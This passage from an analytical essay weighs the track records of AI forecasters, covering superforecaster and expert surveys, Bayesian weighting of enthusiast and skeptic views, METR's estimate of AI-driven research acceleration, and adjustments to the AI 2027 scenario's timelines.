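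The same results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), suggest that superforecasters have learned from earlier misses. Their median date for a model that can handle eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years before the experts'. Over nine months, they raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, though their median date for AGI was still 2047.

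Todd, a member of the panel, reviewed its forecasts and other people's in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. When the leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

His ranking of the panel's groups rests on a handful of questions that he selected, although they include some he got wrong. His verdict on company leaders is weaker because it relies on their public statements instead of answers to the panel's questions, so it depends on which statements are chosen. Musk's date for AI smarter than any human and GM's date for driverless taxis, for example, would make executives look much worse than "a little" too optimistic.

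### Few of the questions are about business

Almost all of these questions are about what AI can do. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament are test scores and a contest medal. Grace's milestones are tasks, and the closest to commercial ones are writing a song good enough for the American Top 40 and a novel that becomes a bestseller. A researcher who misjudged all of them might still have forecast sales or jobs well.

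Only one of the 11 questions in the AI Digest's survey for 2025 was about revenue, and the median respondent's estimate was barely half the true figure. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges did so for the five tests, but only 58% did for revenue, so people were more overconfident about the commercial question than about the technical ones. The organizers asked about revenue again for 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but those answers can't be graded until the year is over.

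The panel covers more commercial questions, and its few early results are again mostly underestimates. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers, however, is probably too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

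Most of the panel's other business forecasts run to 2030 or beyond, but one can be checked early in 2027. The median expert expected people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at 15 top technology companies in 2026. Their share was also about 7% in 2025, down from 15% in 2023.

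## How much weight each record should carry for transformative AI

People argue about robotaxis and AI revenue partly to work out whom to believe about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and governments and companies have to plan before they can tell which are right. A good record should earn a forecaster some trust, and simple arithmetic can help show how much.

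### Turning outcomes into trust

The standard method is Bayes' rule. Someone starts with odds that express how much they trust one camp's view over the other's, and updates them after each outcome:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the outcome if the enthusiasts' view is right ÷ chance if the skeptics' view is right)

Suppose someone trusts the two camps equally, so the odds in favor of the enthusiasts are 1. In 2019, to use invented numbers, an enthusiast might have put the chance that no large robotaxi fleet would exist by the end of 2020 at 20%, and a skeptic might have put it at 90%. No such fleet existed, so the odds fall to 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22.

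At the end of 2024, an enthusiast might have put the chance that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would pass $30 billion within a year at 30%, and a skeptic might have put it at 3%. Revenue reached $30.4 billion, which raises the odds in favor of the enthusiast's view tenfold, from 0.22 to 2.2, or a probability of about 69% (2.2 ÷ 3.2).

| Outcomes counted | Odds for the enthusiasts | Weight on the enthusiasts' view |
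|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| No robotaxi fleet in 2020 | 0.22 | 18% |
| Revenue above $30 billion in 2025 | 10 | 91% |
| Both | 2.2 | 69% |

Which side has the better record depends on which outcomes are counted. Someone who had followed only driverless cars would trust the skeptics, while someone who had followed only AI companies would trust the enthusiasts, even if both counted correctly. This is why lists of famous failures do so little to persuade people on the other side.

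Counting related outcomes as if they were independent also distorts the result. Ford missed its 2021 date for a driverless car. Adding that miss as a second outcome with the same probabilities, 0.2 for enthusiasts and 0.9 for skeptics, would cut the enthusiasts' weight from 69% to 33%. But Ford and Musk both missed largely because driving was harder than the industry thought, and once Musk's fleet had failed to appear, even an enthusiast would have doubted Ford. If the enthusiast then saw a 70% chance that Ford would miss and the skeptic a 95% chance, the enthusiasts' weight would fall only to 62%. The same mistake can also favor enthusiasts. Treating high revenue in 2026 as another independent outcome, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03 again, would raise their weight to 96%.

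The probabilities are the weakest part. In the AI Digest's survey, the 42% of respondents whose 80% ranges missed the true 2025 revenue had probably given such a high figure a chance of about 10% or less. Lowering the enthusiasts' probability from 30% to 10% cuts their weight from 69% to 43%, which puts the skeptics ahead. The skeptics' 3% is also a guess, because the best-known skeptics published no revenue forecast.

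The people making predictions also differ from one outcome to the next. The executives who promised robotaxis were mostly not the people who forecast AI revenue, so giving "enthusiasts" a single weight credits or blames some of them for other people's predictions.

### Does a record with products carry over?

The best argument for giving the commercial record weight in judging forecasts of transformative AI is that many enthusiasts derive both kinds of forecast from one theory. They expect more computing power and better training to make models more capable, capable models to attract customers, and revenue from those customers to pay for more computing power and training. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project quantified part of this theory. They compared the leading company's annualized revenue with an Epoch AI index that combines dozens of tests. Revenue had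 grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. They then guessed how much revenue the company would have when AI could replace its programmers, and calculated when it would reach that level. Forecasters who use this method should lose some trust if revenue falls short of their forecasts and gain some if it keeps up.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's update doubted the link between revenue and AI ability. A company can sell more of the same AI without getting closer to replacing its programmers, and competition can hold down revenue while models improve. The following months supported these doubts. The AI Futures Project had assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, but Anthropic's grew at only about 2.3-fold a year between July and October, while METR found evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

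The podcast host Rob Wiblin gives an extreme example of extending a sales trend too far. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calculated that if Anthropic's growth in the first half of the year continued, its revenue would equal the whole world's output in early 2028. He treated this as a sign of how unusual the growth was. He also thought the revenue had refuted the argument that AI was useless, because few people spend tens of billions of dollars on something that doesn't help them.

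AI companies' revenue can support both skeptics and enthusiasts. The newsletter Second Thoughts described it as amazingly high for such a young technology, but amazingly low if the models were as capable as their test scores implied.

#### Clean tasks and messy ones

Much of the enthusiasts' commercial success comes from programming, where developers can train models on automatically checked results. Wiblin calls such tasks "clean" and contrasts them with "messy" ones such as running a business. In one experiment, an AI managed a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supplier, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On a newer test of month-long office projects, the best model completed an entire project only about 3% of the time.

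Wiblin knows of no test that shows whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is shrinking. The enthusiasts' record on coding tools is good evidence about transformative AI if training on code also improves judgment in other work. Otherwise, their record may only show that they understand programming.

#### No precedent, and few forecasts to grade

Transformative AI would also be unprecedented. Skeptics base their timelines on technologies such as electricity and computers, which could not do most of the work of designing their successors, and enthusiasts who expect AI to do that have no past case to point to. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so AI could transform the economy over several decades without proving them wrong.

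Short-term forecasts do not distinguish the two views well. Epoch AI found that people who expected AGI sooner were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected it later, and Second Thoughts argued that the two sides' predictions will not differ much until AI is close to AGI. Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* replied that useful evidence would come earlier but would need careful interpretation. Lifland is probably right, but the long-range forecasts are still unsettled, so nobody can yet check how well short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy.

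### Faster research inside Anthropic

The enthusiasts' strongest objection to using forecasting records from taxis and hospitals is that AI may speed up AI research without being adopted in those markets. An AI company can use its own model the day it is ready, without a regulator's approval or new customers, and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. Most of the delays that made enthusiasts' predictions about cars too early would be short or absent.

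The best public evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) described this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a slightly broader claim than METR's.

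METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

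Many people who expect rapid progress did not expect this much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. As with revenue, enthusiasts underestimated a change that happened inside software companies.

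The finding's implications for transformative AI depend on whether the speed-up grows. If progress continues at twice the old pace, twenty years of work will take ten. But if each further year's worth of progress doubled the speed again, the next year's worth would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so the total time would never exceed one year. Using real data, Cotra (2026) similarly finds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

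Something will limit how much AI can speed up research. Wiblin points out that a company that replaced all its staff with AI might only double its research speed if computing power is the limit, or it might speed up tenfold or twentyfold. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific obstacles, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

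The date when the speed-up began is also disputed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

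Even very fast research would transform the economy only if its results were used outside the laboratory. In METR (2025), a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters considered what would happen if AI could automate its own research. People in the field disagree about whether this would transform the economy. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI now expect AGI soon but think it will change the real world slowly. She suggests asking them how many years of progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in a single year if AI did all the intellectual work. Someone who answers "one and a half" is still a skeptic about transformative AI, even if they expect AGI soon.

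### Stretching AI 2027 to fit events

Instead of asking which camp to trust, a reader can take one detailed forecast and adjust its speed. Kokotajlo's group does this with *AI 2027* in four steps. The group wrote a detailed story of how AI would develop, waited, and checked whether events were following it. Since they roughly were, the group estimated how fast the world was moving through the story and stretched the remaining dates:

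new date = April 2025 + (time from April 2025 to the event in the scenario ÷ pace)

The February 2026 review put the pace at about 65%. The August review put it at 70% to 90%.

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the scenario | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

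In February the AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the start of its range from late 2027 to mid-2028 and the end from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

This method makes better use of errors than a list of hits and misses. A forecaster who was 35% too fast on everything would have a terrible hit rate, but a simple correction would make their scenario very useful. No prominent skeptic has published anything detailed enough to correct this way.

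The method's main weakness is that its "pace" averages things that moved at very different speeds. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. The length of the coding tasks AI could handle grew at either 104% or 66% of the expected pace, depending on which curve the group graded, a choice it faced because it had published a graph with an error. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

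The most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was also the furthest behind. Second Thoughts noted that the group scored it at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that this was mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up had been in early 2025, and that it had since grown at about the expected rate. This explanation is fair, but it means the group had misjudged the present as well as the future. Nine months later, Mowshowitz judged METR's finding to be several months ahead of the scenario. The two measures aren't the same, but measures that can move from far behind to ahead in less than a year aren't yet reliable enough for setting dates.

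Some of the improvement between February and August came from a change in what the group graded. It dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among its worst. Its biggest error was on public attention to AI, and after a survey showed no increase, it said it might have chosen a better measure. Each change is defensible, but forecasters who revise their measures after seeing the results tend to look better.

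Changing a scenario's pace also leaves its sequence of events the same. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories. In one, AI improves steadily until early 2027. In the other, it suddenly takes over most office work. A match with the steady part is little evidence about whether the sudden part will happen, and if it never does, adjusting the pace can't correct the forecast. The scenario also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group now thinks was a miss.

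The scenario also did not state what its authors thought most likely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that adding detail makes a story more useful but less likely to come true. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but in a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of the scenario's authors called it roughly their "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction at the time". If so, events moving at 75% of the scenario's pace could be close to what that author expected from the start.

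Kokotajlo himself gives the method little weight. In August he used it to move his forecast for automated coding one month earlier.

### Where the long-range forecasts stand

The group now uses other forecasting methods, which are also easy to check by hand. The August update defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028.

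The date depends heavily on the starting figure. Kokotajlo regards a speed-up of 1.04 times, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as close to the lowest plausible value. Starting there, the gain would need to double almost nine times, and the date would move to the spring of 2030.

These forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's August figures, as quoted by readers, were a median of November 2028 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, and a 23% chance of it by the end of 2027. By late November, after METR's report, he expected superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Moving that far in three months is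 reasonable if the new evidence is strong, but it shows how uncertain the August forecast was.

Other people changed their minds in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. A year earlier, Patel thought it would take a decade or two to automate most office jobs. Ege Erdil of Mechanize still has a median of 2040 for full automation, but he sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

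The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. Its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

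Those dates are earlier than the panel's overall forecast because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Allowing for that possibility, the Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall forecast reaches even odds some time after 2050.

The panel also answered a question closer to transformative AI. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, which they were asked to treat as a technology of the millennium. This is higher than the 20% chance they gave to AGI by 2039, which implies that many of them think AI could transform society without meeting the strict definition of AGI. The panel answered before METR's report and before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so it may forecast earlier dates next time.

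| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Strictly defined AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Strictly defined AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
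| Marcus, for 2026 | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | Not before 2048 |

Marcus and Brooks are the hardest to compare with the others. Marcus's forecast covers only the next year, so someone who expects AGI in 2029 could agree with it. Brooks set his date for a robot with a dog's grasp of the physical world, but a machine could transform office work and science without that. Neither has given a probability of transformative AI by a particular year, and their views would be much easier to weigh if they had.

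### Three ways to combine them

Anyone who wants a single estimate has to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. They can weight the two camps equally, weight each camp by subject, or rely only on people who publish numbers. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that transformative AI by 2040 requires AI to master office and research work and then spread through the physical economy. An enthusiast who puts the chance of each step at 80% gets a 64% chance of both, while a skeptic who puts each at 10% gets 1%.

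| Method | Chance of transformative AI by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Only people who publish numbers, if all are enthusiasts | 64% |
| One weight from both earlier outcomes (69% on enthusiasts) | 44% |
| Equal weights | 33% |
| Weights by subject (91% on enthusiasts for software, 18% for the physical economy) | 17% |

Giving every forecaster equal weight ignores their records, but it avoids the biggest problem with weighting by record, which is that a person can pick outcomes to favor either side. Averaging also has some evidence behind it, since the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Someone still has to decide whose forecasts to include, and an average of Musk and Brooks is very different from an average of several hundred specialists.

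Relying on people who publish numbers rewards them for risking being wrong, and theirs are the only forecasts anyone can grade. But people who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to publish a date. Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% or more average at least 35%. If two skeptics who have published nothing would each have said 2%, the average of all four would be at least 18.5%. Leaving out people who gave no number treats them as having no opinion, when many of them think the event is very unlikely.

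Weighting by subject uses more of the record than the other two methods. Enthusiasts have been closer on software and skeptics on machines and jobs, so a reader can reasonably give enthusiasts more weight on whether AI will automate its own research and skeptics more weight on how quickly factories and hospitals will change.

The low weight on enthusiasts for the physical economy is the method's weak point, because it is based on cars that human engineers developed. If AI did the engineering, robots and vehicles might improve much faster than they did in the 2010s, and the skeptics' record on them would be a poor guide. Raising the enthusiasts' weight for the physical economy from 18% to 50% would raise the final estimate from 17% to 33%, the same estimate that equal weights give.
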